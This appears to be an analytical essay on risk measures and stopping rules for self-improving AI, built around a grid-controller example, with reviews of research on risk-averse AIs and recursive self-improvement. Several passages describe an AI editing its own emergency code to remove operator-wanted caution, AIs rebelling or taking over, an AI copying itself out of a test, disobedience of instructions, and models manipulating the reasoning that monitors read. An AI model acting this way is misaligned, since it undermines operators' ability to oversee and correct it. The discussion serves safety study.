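Edit A scores 7.6, B scores −18 and C scores about 4. B is ruled out without any tail term, and a collapse counts as exactly 125 times as bad as a blackout. A is still the best edit, whereas a penalty weight of 0.05 with q at 1 percent favoured C. Operators who prefer C can make it score highest here too by raising the coefficient from 0.001 to about 0.011.

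When failures are rarer than q, the penalty only multiplies the expected loss, so the two approaches have the same form. Strict priority for low tail loss is harder to reconcile with the axioms because it violates continuity. It rejects an edit with an enormous gain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of a local outage, and would still reject it at any smaller chance above zero.

### A preference that reverses

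CVaR departs from expected utility when the losses fill the tail. Suppose q is 10 percent and a storm has reached the region. The controller can cut off some customers, for a certain loss of 50, or reroute power, with a 90 percent chance of losing 40 and a 10 percent chance of losing 100. The tail loss is 50 for cutting off customers and 100 for rerouting, so a controller that minimises CVaR cuts them off.

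The day before, the forecast gave the storm a 10 percent chance of arriving, and there would be no loss if it missed. A plan to cut off customers had a tail loss of 50. A plan to reroute had a 9 percent chance of losing 40 and a 1 percent chance of losing 100, so its tail loss was 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 46. The same controller therefore ranked rerouting higher. Both plans have the same result if the storm misses, so by independence the forecast should not have changed the ranking.

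The reversal happens because, on the day before, the storm outcomes make up the entire worst tenth, so CVaR averages all of them, good and bad. Once the storm arrives, CVaR averages only the worst tenth of the outcomes that are still possible.

An expected-utility maximiser may favour either action, depending on how it values losses. It reroutes if disutility is proportional to the loss, and cuts off customers if disutility is proportional to the cube of the loss. In either case, it makes the same choice on both days.

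The full risk-adjusted objective has the same problem in a milder form. With these figures, the preference reverses only if λ is above 0.08, so operators who use 0.05 would not see a reversal. For any positive λ, however, the preference reverses if the certain loss is only slightly above 46.

### A reason to rewrite the later self

The storm also shows how a plan can fail, because the controller decides in advance to reroute but recalculates when the storm arrives and does the opposite. Gagne and Dayan, who call this problem "time inconsistency", give a similar example with rewards. An agent has a 90 percent chance of a reward of 2 and a 10 percent chance of reaching a state called B. In B, it can take nothing or gamble on a 90 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 10 percent chance of losing 2. At the start, the worst tenth of outcomes averages 0.7 if the agent plans to gamble and 0 if it plans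 to take nothing, so it plans to gamble. Once it is in B, the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes is a loss of 2, so it abandons the plan.

A controller that can predict it will later change its decision has a reason to prevent the change. If it expects to cut off customers after all, its tail loss (CVaR) today is 50 instead of 46. A guaranteed fee raises CVaR by exactly the amount of the fee, so the controller would pay any fee below 4 units to commit to not cutting them off.

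A self-improving system may be able to bind itself to its current plan with little effort, by editing the code that will make its decisions in an emergency. The edit would count as an improvement under the system's current objective, even though it adds no skill and removes caution that the operators wanted. An expected-utility maximiser with a fixed utility function doesn't have this reason to edit itself, because it expects its later self to carry out the plan anyway, though it may have other reasons to change its utility function.

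### Commitment and nested measures

One repair is to build the commitment into the objective. The system evaluates risk only once, from the starting point, and adjusts q after each event so that later choices fit the original plan. When the storm arrives, q rises from 10 to 100 percent, so the controller minimises expected loss and reroutes as planned.

The drawback is that the system stops being risk-averse just when things have gone badly. Gagne and Dayan illustrate this with an agent on a grid of squares above a lava pit. The reward is 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling into the pit. The agent can slip down a row on any move, and is twice as likely to slip when moving right. With q at 18 percent, the committed agent heads right from every square, even along the edge of the pit, although an agent that started there with the same q would head left.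 An agent that reapplies the same q at every step also sets out to the right, but turns back if it slips.

A committed system must also keep a record of where it started and how unlikely each event since then was. This is awkward for a system that replaces its own software. If every new version resets q to 10 percent, the inconsistency returns with each edit. If the new version inherits an adjusted q instead, an error in the record could leave it with no caution at all.

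The other repair is to nest the risk measure, so that each stage applies CVaR to the next stage's CVaR:

L₁ + CVaR_q( L₂ + CVaR_q( L₃ + … ) )

Andrzej Ruszczyński developed measures of this kind in his 2010 work on dynamic programming. The system plans backwards from the last stage, so each earlier calculation already includes the later choices. In the storm example, the nested tail loss on both days is 50 for cutting off customers and 100 for rerouting, so the controller chooses the same action on both days.

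Nesting can make a system extremely cautious, because each stage can multiply the probability of a loss by 1/q. Gagne and Dayan extend their first example with a loss of 5 that occurs only after several unlikely steps. Even after the agent has reached B, the probability of this loss is one in a thousand. To avoid it, the nested agent accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 at the start and gives up a 90 percent chance of gaining 2.

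For a system that makes one edit a month, twelve nested stages with q at 1 percent could multiply a probability by up to 100¹², so almost any conceivable collapse could count as certain. To keep the total multiplier at 100, q would have to be about 68 percent each month. A collapse that develops within a single month would then be weighted at less than 1.5 times its expected loss, which is almost no tail penalty.

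The exponential measure that Howard and Matheson used needs neither repair. It ranks options by the expected value of e^(θL), a disutility function, so it satisfies independence and the agent keeps to its plans. Its drawback is still its sensitivity to θ, as edit B showed.

### Buchak's defence of risk attitudes

The philosopher Lara Buchak denies that rationality requires independence. She describes preferences in expected utility theory as combining two attitudes, utilities and credences (degrees of belief). Her risk-weighted theory adds a third, the agent's attitude to risk. Two operators may agree on how bad and how likely a blackout is, but disagree about how much a guaranteed minimum matters compared with a good average.

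To calculate risk-weighted expected utility, order the outcomes from the worst, u₁, to the best. Then start from the worst and add each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂) · (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) · (u₃ − u₂) + …

P₂ is the probability of doing at least as well as u₂, and so on. If r(P) = P, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(P) = P², the agent gives less weight to uncertain improvements. A then scores −190 + 0.99² × 200, or about 6, while B scores about 2 and C about 3. For rare failures like these, squaring P roughly doubles the expected loss.

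CVaR is a special case of this formula, with utility equal to minus the loss and r(P) = max(0, 1 − (1 − P)/q). Buchak's defence therefore also helps justify the tail penalty, but this r is extreme because it gives no weight to differences outside the worst fraction q of outcomes.

Part of the case for her theory comes from the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and v. Expected utility theory produces the first preference only if v is below 1.1, and the second only if v is above 1.1. With r(P) = P², her theory produces both for any v between 1.21 and 2.99.

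Armendt (2013), in *On Risk and Rationality*, adds an argument based on a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. If a person rejects small gambles at every level of wealth only because of the shape of their utility function, they must also reject large gambles that almost everyone would accept. For example, someone who always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. This strongly suggests that utility alone does not explain ordinary caution. The argument is weaker when applied to what a machine should do, because ordinary caution over small sums may be a mistake.

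In *No escape from Allais*, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) maintain that Buchak's theory applies only in a "grand world" setting, where outcomes include everything that matters to the agent. They argue that the theory then has difficulty producing the usual Allais choices, because a person who receives a certain million dollars still faces illness and other risks, so the million isn't a certain outcome. Buchak (2017) had answered an earlier version of this criticism in two ways in *Replies to Commentators*, and Thoma and Weisberg find technical and philosophical problems with both.

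The dispute also matters in practice for the grid. During the storm, the controller cut off customers because the certain loss of 50 had a lower CVaR than rerouting. If there is also an independent 10 percent chance of an earthquake that adds 1,000 to the loss, the worst tenth of outcomes consists entirely of earthquakes. The tail loss is then 1,050 if the controller cuts off customers and 1,046 if it reroutes, so it reroutes because of a risk it cannot influence. Operators who use CVaR must therefore decide which other risks to include in L, since this can change what the controller does.

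Briggs has objected that Buchak's agents lose a valuable way to simplify decisions. This loss matters in the storm example, where an expected-utility maximiser can decide what to do without knowing how likely the storm was, but a CVaR minimiser that keeps its commitments cannot. Richard Pettigrew argues that expected utility can represent the preferences of Buchak's agents if the description of each outcome includes the risk that led to it. A blackout that follows a reckless choice may then have a lower utility than one that follows a careful choice. Buchak rejects both arguments but grants that they reveal some drawbacks of her theory.

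Pettigrew's approach preserves the axioms but is of little use to an engineer, because it makes the utility of a blackout depend on events that could have happened but did not. Buchak may well be right that a person with the kind of risk attitude she describes can be rational. But for a system that can edit its own decision procedure, the instability is a practical problem whether or not it is irrational, so any tail term needs one of the repairs.

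### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

Expected utility has its own difficulty with extreme losses. With the extra disutility of 0.001 · L², a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 5 million units lowers expected utility by 25 units, more than the gains of A and B together. Nobody can distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance, yet the choice here depends on that difference. The steeper the utility function, the more the choice depends on the most remote scenario the analyst included.

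The economist Martin Weitzman took this to its limit in 2009, in work on climate change that produced what he called the dismal theorem. He considered a society that has to estimate from limited data how variable its future consumption will be. This uncertainty gives the forecast a fat tail. If s is the size of a fall in consumption, measured on a logarithmic scale, the probability of such a fall shrinks only as a power of s, say 1/s¹⁰. The value of one extra unit of consumption after the fall grows like e^(ηs), where η measures risk aversion. Its expected value is then roughly

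∫ e^(ηs) · (1/s¹⁰) ds

over all large s. Exponential growth eventually outruns any power, so the integral is infinite. Taken literally, society should give up almost everything today to have slightly more in the worst futures. More data would raise the power from 10 to perhaps 20, but the integral would still be infinite. William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. For instance, extra consumption has to become infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero.

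The same thing would happen to a grid operator who combined exponential disutility with a fat-tailed model of losses. Every option, including the incumbent, would score minus infinity, so the operator could not rank them. CVaR can still be finite when losses are fat-tailed. If the chance of a loss above x falls like 1/x², CVaR is exactly twice VaR, however small q is. If the chance falls like 1/x or more slowly, the expected loss is infinite, and so is CVaR.

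Bounding the utility function removes the infinities. Suppose the operators cap disutility at 30,000, the disutility of B's collapse. An edit with half B's chance of failure but a loss of 5 million instead of 5,000 would have an expected disutility of 15, against 30 for B, so the operators would prefer it to B. Beyond the cap, bounded utility is as insensitive to severity as VaR. A cap suits outcomes such as ruin, after which little is left to lose, although a small chance of ruin adds up when a system takes it with every edit. For less final outcomes, the operators have to set the cap well above any loss they can imagine, and remote scenarios then regain much of their influence.

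### AI systems with diminishing marginal utility

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making AI systems risk-averse through the utility function alone. It focuses mainly on AI systems that have acquired goals their developers did not intend and might rebel to get the resources to pursue them. Developers could pay such a system to cooperate. But if its utility rose in proportion to its resources, and it believed it had a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, even a guaranteed payment would have to exceed half the universe's resources.

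Forethought therefore recommends training AI systems to value resources with steeply diminishing marginal utility, ideally according to the function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. With α = 0.01, the system prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

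Because this utility never exceeds 1, a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe is worth at most 0.5. If the system believes there is a 51 percent chance that humans will keep a promise to pay x dollars, it cooperates when

0.51 · (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This gives x > 100 · ln 51, or about $394. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, that is about 10 cents a day. The result doesn't require a precise α. If α is one in a million, the system is almost risk-neutral about $1,000 and still accepts a payment worth about $3.94 million. A much larger α would backfire, because the system might steal $10 with near certainty instead of working for a less certain $394. The arrangement also fails if the system is more confident of a successful takeover than of being paid.

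Forethought prefers CARA to theories like Buchak's partly because it satisfies all four axioms. CARA also makes choices independent of unrelated risks, so an earthquake could not change the controller's response to the storm. And a CARA agent that rejects a gamble once also rejects any number of independent copies of it, so the prospect of repetition doesn't make it bolder. Forethought concludes that an AI system would have little reason to argue itself out of these preferences, though it grants that they seem unwise to a human. Consistency removes one motive for self-modification, but the system could still have others.

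Forethought's function is the exponential measure from earlier, applied to wealth. If the grid's operators used it with α = 0.01 per unit, the certain equivalents would be about 3.8 for A, −4,297 for B and 3.9 for C. C would rank just above A, even though the function has no tail term.

However, CARA utility has no lower bound. In one of Forethought's examples, a system gives up a near-certain gain of any number of paperclips it values to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 paperclips it hates. By the same arithmetic, edit B would be acceptable only if its chance of collapse were below about 2.5 × 10⁻²³, which no test could establish. Forethought acknowledges that such a system might disobey instructions that slightly raise the risk of catastrophe, and advises against combining CARA with an unconstrained goal such as maximising human welfare. It thinks CARA better suits systems that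 follow instructions within set limits, since they would treat serious disobedience as the catastrophe.

Developers of language models also use CVaR, for a different purpose. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, RA-RLHF, that trains a model to do better on its lowest-scoring responses to reduce rare harmful output. The risk there concerns the training score, not resources the model might control. RA-RLHF fixes the level of caution during training, whereas the paper's newer method trains one model that can operate at different levels. Such a model could in principle change q as a commitment requires, but whoever controlled the setting could also turn the caution off.

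It is unclear whether current models have anything like a stable utility function. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that some standard utility functions fitted models trained to follow instructions, but none of the functions tested was a good fit for models with only pretraining or models further trained on human preferences.

Training can at least make language models choose more cautiously. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously between low-stakes gambles. According to Forethought, the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high stakes. The choices were hypothetical, so they are weak evidence about how a capable system would behave if it had a real opportunity to seize power.

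In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried a less direct method on four larger models. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, gave them to a copy of each model, and trained the original to respond as the copy did. The main test used choices between two options with stated probabilities, and the training questions included no choices of this kind.

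One test question gives the model a bank balance of $70,000. It can choose an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000. If the chosen gamble fails, it loses the whole balance. With α = 0.01, the first option is correct, although its expected gain is about $665,000 lower. At these stakes, a CARA agent's choice depends almost entirely on the chance of the loss.

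On the main test, the two Gemma models learned to show the character almost as well as their prompted copies did, while the two Qwen models improved much less. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the questions, however, the best Qwen versions chose correctly 90 and 95 percent of the time, against 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on the original format. On Gemma, the direct methods did as well or better. Taking the best of twelve versions also makes the new method look better than it is. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it would accept a gamble only just worth taking.

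As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. A self-improving system with this preference could reject an edit whose benefits appear only after several later edits, even if the edit added no risk.

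## Many modifications in a row: cumulative risk and when to stop

The grid's control system will propose a new edit every month. A chance of disaster that the operators would accept once can be far too high when repeated every month, even if no edit is riskier than the last.

### How small risks add up

Suppose every edit has the same probability p of ruin, a failure after which no further gain or correction is possible. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting through n edits is

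(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1 percent, the same as edit B's chance of collapse, the chance of avoiding ruin is 99 percent after ten edits, 90 percent after 100 and 37 percent after 1,000. By the 693rd edit, ruin is more likely than not to have occurred. Reaching that point takes 58 years at one edit a month, or 29 days at one an hour. Limiting the risk of each edit therefore doesn't limit the total risk unless the number of edits is also limited.

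Cumulative risk also depends on whether the edits' risks are independent. If every edit relies on the same simulator, and there is a 0.1 percent chance that the simulator hides an error that would make any edit fatal, the first edit carries the whole risk and the next 999 add none. Most real cases lie between this one and full independence. Suppose the operators don't know whether their process produces edits with a ruin probability of 0.01 percent or 0.19 percent, and consider the two equally likely. The average is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of surviving 1,000 edits is now 53 percent. Survival is also evidence for the safer process, whose probability rises from 50 to 86 percent after 1,000 edits without ruin. This evidence no longer applies once the process changes, and a self-improving system may change it with any edit.

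Whether or not the failures are independent, the total probability of ruin never exceeds the sum of the separate probabilities. The operators can therefore cap the total by making each edit's allowance smaller than the last. One schedule allows the k-th edit a ruin probability of

δ / [k(k + 1)]

where δ is the total that the operators will accept. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel, and the first n allowances add up to δ · n/(n + 1), which is always less than δ. With δ at 1 percent, the first edit may have a ruin probability of 0.5 percent, the tenth 0.009 percent and the hundredth about one in a million. The system then has at least a 99 percent chance of never reaching ruin, however many edits it adopts. Some statistical tests ration their chances of a wrong acceptance in a similar way.

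Ruin can be inevitable even if each edit is less risky than the last. If the k-th edit had a ruin probability of δ/k, the sum of these probabilities would grow without limit, and with independent failures the system would eventually come to ruin. This could take a very long time, since at δ = 1 percent the chance of surviving 1,000 edits is still 93 percent.

The faster schedule is hard to follow because the hundredth edit must carry about 1/5,000 of the first edit's risk. Safeguards rarely improve that quickly, and later edits may be harder to check because the system has become more complex. If the operators cannot get any edit's risk below 0.1 percent, they must stop after at most ten edits to keep the total risk within 1 percent.

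### Reversible failures and ruin

Repetition makes a reversible risk easier to accept. Suppose the operators adopt 100 edits like A, each with a gain of 10 and a 1 percent chance of a blackout that causes a loss of 200, and the gains and losses add up. The chance of at least one blackout is 63 percent. But the expected net total is 800, and the total falls below zero only if there are six or more blackouts, which has a chance of about one in 1,900. Operators might therefore reasonably accept a hundred such edits even if they would reject a single one.

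Ruin also ends the series of edits, so it does not average out in this way. If the operators expected to adopt 99 more edits worth 12 units each, a collapse at the first edit would do 5,000 units of damage and lose them 1,188 units of future gain. Larger expected gains from later edits therefore justify more caution now.

Some edits change which failures are reversible. Deleting the backup of the previous software to save storage causes no immediate harm, but if a later edit causes a failure that the operators could have undone in five hours with the backup, the loss may now be permanent. An analyst who examined only the later edit would blame it for the whole loss.

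### A stopping rule for expected value

Suppose each successful edit multiplies the system's value W by 1 + g, and each edit has a probability p of reducing that value to zero for good. The expected value after one more edit is

(1 − p)(1 + g) · W

This is greater than W, the value of stopping now, exactly when

p < g / (1 + g)

A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about expected value, keeps accepting edits as long as p is below this threshold. With g at 10 percent the threshold is 9.1 percent, so the agent accepts an edit with a 5 percent chance of ruin. Each such edit multiplies the expected value by 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, and after 100 edits the expected value is about 82 times the starting value. However, ruin is more likely than not by the 14th edit, and the chance that the system survives all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent. Ruin leaves the system worth nothing, so the expected value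 comes entirely from the small chance that it survives and is worth nearly 13,800 times its starting value.

If g and p are constant, stopping one edit later always has a higher expected value, so stopping after 101 edits is better than stopping after 100. But an agent that never stops is certain to end in ruin, so the problem has no best solution in this form.

In practice, gains usually shrink as the easy improvements run out. Suppose the first edit brings a 10 percent gain, each later gain is 0.95 times the one before, and p stays at 5 percent. The gain falls below the required 5.3 percent after 13 edits, and the agent stops. By then it has accepted a 49 percent chance of ruin for an expected value only 31 percent above the start. Many people would consider this a bad trade-off, although every edit passed the test.

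Looking one edit ahead is enough here because gains only fall from one edit to the next. If a poor edit could make a much better one possible, as with the demand forecast, which is useful only after a second edit, the agent would have to compare whole sequences of edits. It must also keep to its plan to stop, which a system that reapplies CVaR at every stage may fail to do.

### Logarithmic and bounded utility

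An agent whose marginal utility declines will stop sooner, because as the system becomes more valuable there is more to lose and each further gain adds less utility. If u(W) is the utility of the present value and ruin has a utility of zero, the agent continues while

(1 − p) · u((1 + g)W) > u(W)

With u(W) = ln W and ruin at W = 0, the utility of ruin would be minus infinity, and the agent would reject every edit with any chance of ruin. To get a usable answer, the operators have to decide how bad ruin is. Suppose they think that a controller worth half as much as today's would be no better than none at all. Setting today's value at 1, they could use ln(2W), which rises without limit, or 1 − 1/(2W), which never exceeds 1. Both are zero at W = ½. With g at 10 percent and p at 5 percent, the results are:

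| Utility | Edits before stopping | Value if the system survives | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | No limit | Grows without limit | Falls to zero |
| ln(2W) | 12 | 3.1 | 54% |
| 1 − 1/(2W) | 4 | 1.5 | 81% |

The bound also limits how much risk any gain can justify. Utility starts at 0.5 and can at most double, so even an edit that would yield infinite value if it succeeded would not justify more than a 50 percent chance of ruin. Once utility reaches 0.9, the limit falls to 10 percent. Under logarithmic utility, by contrast, a large enough gain justifies any chance of ruin short of certainty.

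### The Kelly criterion

Logarithms also appear in the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. It gives the share of a fortune that a gambler should stake on each of a long series of favourable bets. The equivalent for software is a staged rollout. Suppose the operators install each edit in only a share f of their installations, a failure destroys only that share, and they can spread what remains across the installations again before the next edit. A success then multiplies total value by 1 + fg and a failure by 1 − f, so the average logarithmic growth per edit is

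(1 − p) · ln(1 + fg) + p · ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the best share:

f = 1 − p − p/g

For g = 10 percent and p = 5 percent, the Kelly share f is 45 percent. The formula gives a share above zero exactly when p is below g/(1 + g), so a Kelly gambler and a risk-neutral agent agree on which edits are worth trying but disagree on how much to expose. In a typical run of 100 edits, five fail, and the Kelly gambler ends with 3.3 times the starting value. The gambler's expected value is 7.4 times the start, far below the 82 times of full exposure, but the full-exposure figure comes entirely from the one run in 170 without a failure. At an exposure of 90 percent, the expected value still rises with every edit, while a typical run ends with less than 4 percent of its starting value.

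In the long run, a gambler who follows the criterion almost certainly overtakes one who always stakes some other share. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that this does not make it the best rule for someone whose utility isn't logarithmic, and he was right. A more practical difficulty for self-improving systems is that the rule works only if a failure stays within the exposed share. A blackout may stop at a region's border, but a collapse that spreads through connected grids, or an AI system that copies itself out of its test environment, would not stay within the 45 percent. If a failure can destroy everything, f is effectively 1, whatever share the operators intended to expose.

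### Growth against extinction

Developers deciding whether to run a self-improvement loop face the same trade-off on a larger scale. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) models a society that can use advanced AI to grow richer but risks extinction while it does so. In his simpler model, running the AI for T years raises consumption per person from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−pT). Jones treats all the growth and risk as happening at once, after which consumption stays constant forever if humanity survives.

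Society should keep the AI running until

v(c) = g / p

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g and puts every future year at risk with probability p, and at this point the two effects balance. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so Jones sets v at 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they then have more to live for and less use for extra money.

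How fast v rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption declines. Utility is logarithmic when γ is 1 and bounded when γ is above 1, and γ = 2 gives a function of the same form as 1 − 1/(2W). Jones assumes growth of 10 percent a year, which is very fast by historical standards, and an annual extinction risk of 1 percent:

| γ | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
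|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

In each case g/p is 10, so society continues until v has risen from 6 to 10. With logarithmic utility, that requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead, g/p is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so society should not run the AI at all under any of the three utility functions. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses the jump from 40 years to none to warn against relying on the logarithmic result.

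His richer model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Society can adopt the AI once, at a one-time risk of extinction, and asks how large a risk would be worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once (a "singularity"), and the death rate may also fall by half. The highest acceptable extinction risks are:

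| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Singularity | Singularity, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When utility is bounded, infinite consumption is worth only slightly more than fast growth. Longer lives make a much larger difference, because extra years do not lose value as extra consumption does. Giving more weight to the distant future strengthens both effects. With γ = 2, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk for a singularity from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if people live no longer than before, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if the death rate halves.

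The 91 percent figure is a reason to doubt at least one of the assumptions behind it. Jones adds up the utility of everyone who will ever live, so halving the death rate creates an enormous benefit in extra people and extra years of life. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though he acknowledges that many people disagree. For anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, all these limits should be lower.

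The AI researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 percent if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he hopes the world will do better than that, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). This is one expert's judgement, and a takeover might not kill everyone, but a 50 percent risk of extinction would exceed every limit in the table for γ of 2 or 3.

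Jones leaves out the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If a delay cuts a one-time risk from 5 to 2.5 percent, the chance of success rises from 95 to 97.5 percent, a relative gain of 2.6 percent. If each year of waiting reduces the value of the outcome by 1 percent, waiting is worthwhile for up to about two and a half years. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to Jones's model. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the code behind the pause results. With the corrected code, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

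### When two parties can start the loop

Jones's society makes a single decision for everyone. In reality, a company or country that stops may see another continue. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses this as a game between two parties who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the party that starts and nothing to the other. It also causes an expected damage r, which both parties suffer in full. The payoffs to either party are:

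| Case | Both start | Only this party starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up, r = ¼ | ½ | ¾ | −¼ | 0 |
| Risks add up, r = ¾ | −½ | ¼ | −¾ | 0 |
| Risks add up, r = 1½ | −2 | −½ | −1½ | 0 |
| Risks overlap completely, r = 1½ | −½ | −½ | −1½ | 0 |

When the risks add up, starting changes a party's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other does. At r = ¼, both parties start and both are better off. At r = ¾, both still start, but each ends up with −½ instead of the 0 it would have had if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which occurs whenever r is between ½ and 1. At r = 1½, neither party has a reason to start, because the damage to itself exceeds the benefit. People who believe the risk is very high and also describe the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma are therefore making two claims that are inconsistent in this version of the game.

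The risks might instead overlap. Perhaps recursive self-improvement is always fatal or never fatal, and nobody knows which, so two attempts are no more dangerous than one. At r = 1½, each party then does best to hold back if the other does. But if the other party starts, the damage r will occur anyway, and a party that also starts at least gets the benefit. It is therefore stable for both to hold back, and also for both to start. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and live in a duplex that may be made of extremely flammable material. Neither would light a candle if living there alone, but if the neighbour's candles are already burning, giving up one's own doesn't make the house any safer.

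He finds it odd that anyone would end up in the dangerous equilibrium, since lighting no candles seems the natural starting point. His best explanation is habit. The neighbours always lit tiny candles without harm, and now only large ones are for sale. Similarly, developers may expect each other to continue because they always have.

Conitzer's payoffs also show how confident a party must be in the other's restraint to hold back itself when the risks overlap. If the other party holds back with probability x, holding back has an expected loss of (1 − x) · r, while starting has a loss of r − 1. Holding back is better when x is above 1/r. A party needs to be 67 percent sure of the other's restraint at r = 1½, but only 10 percent sure at r = 10. Parties who agree that the danger is very high therefore need less assurance about each other than parties who consider it moderate. A dispute about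 the size of r may be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than a lack of verification.

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. He also stresses that a single button is a simplification, because many attempts at self-improvement will fail and developers may never face one clear decision. They could create such a decision point by defining a red line.

### Thresholds for the loop

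It is difficult to define when to stop. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed. The suggestions ranged from fixing vulnerabilities in computer networks to making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer explains this range by saying that people had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI, others an AI that acts independently in the physical world, and others one whose reasoning humans could not follow at all. Better network security helps with a stronger version of today's AI but does very little about an AI whose reasoning humans cannot follow.

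One answer is to require human consent. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a call by international scientists for a red line against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval. Approval offers little protection if the people giving it cannot understand the proposal. Conitzer points out that experienced judges already tend to defer to simple software that labels a defendant "high-risk".

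A more detailed scheme ties the safeguards to how much of the loop the AI controls. Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026) carries a proposal with five levels:

| What the AI does | What the regulator requires |
|---|---|
| Ordinary help with research | Nothing extra |
| Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation and saved logs |
| Proposes its own hypotheses and changes its structure | Limits on resources and permissions, external tests |
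| Carries out most of the research process | A special licence and continuous audit |
| Runs the complete loop | No unsupervised development; international assessment of every experiment |

The proposal also bars any system from controlling every step of its own evaluation, and requires humans to approve all major changes before deployment. Its levels depend on what the AI does, which an inspector can observe more easily than a probability of ruin. But the levels don't limit the number of changes. A system that optimises towards a fixed goal could make thousands of small edits at the second level, and the risks would still add up.

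The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is working on the same problem. In August 2026 it started a research initiative with the Future of Life Institute and an $875,000 grant (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). In the first article of a series, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson approaches thresholds by looking at how the whole system is configured. Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. According to the institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* page, there is broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight but "no consensus on what that should look like".

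The distinction already matters in practice. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, so the highest of Huxiu's five levels is still empty as far as anyone outside the companies knows. But Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. Its author, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, supports laws that keep humans in control of AI development. But he worries that fear of an uncontrollable loop will lead to rules against any use of AI to improve AI, which has long been normal practice in the field. A threshold set too low would create this problem by stopping many changes with large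 gains and reversible failures.

### OpenAI's conditions for continuing

In September 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI set out several positions on when to proceed. It wrote that "we should not pursue" fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely" (Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that AI development should move as quickly as confidence in safety allows. He favoured continuing development with stronger safeguards, and coordinated slowdowns when confidence falls behind (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). He expected confidence in monitoring in particular to limit the pace increasingly, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning,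 which monitors read for signs of trouble.

This is a stopping rule without numbers. It uses confidence in place of p and does not specify how much confidence is enough. One advantage over a fixed timetable is that a developer who cannot estimate the risk has to wait.

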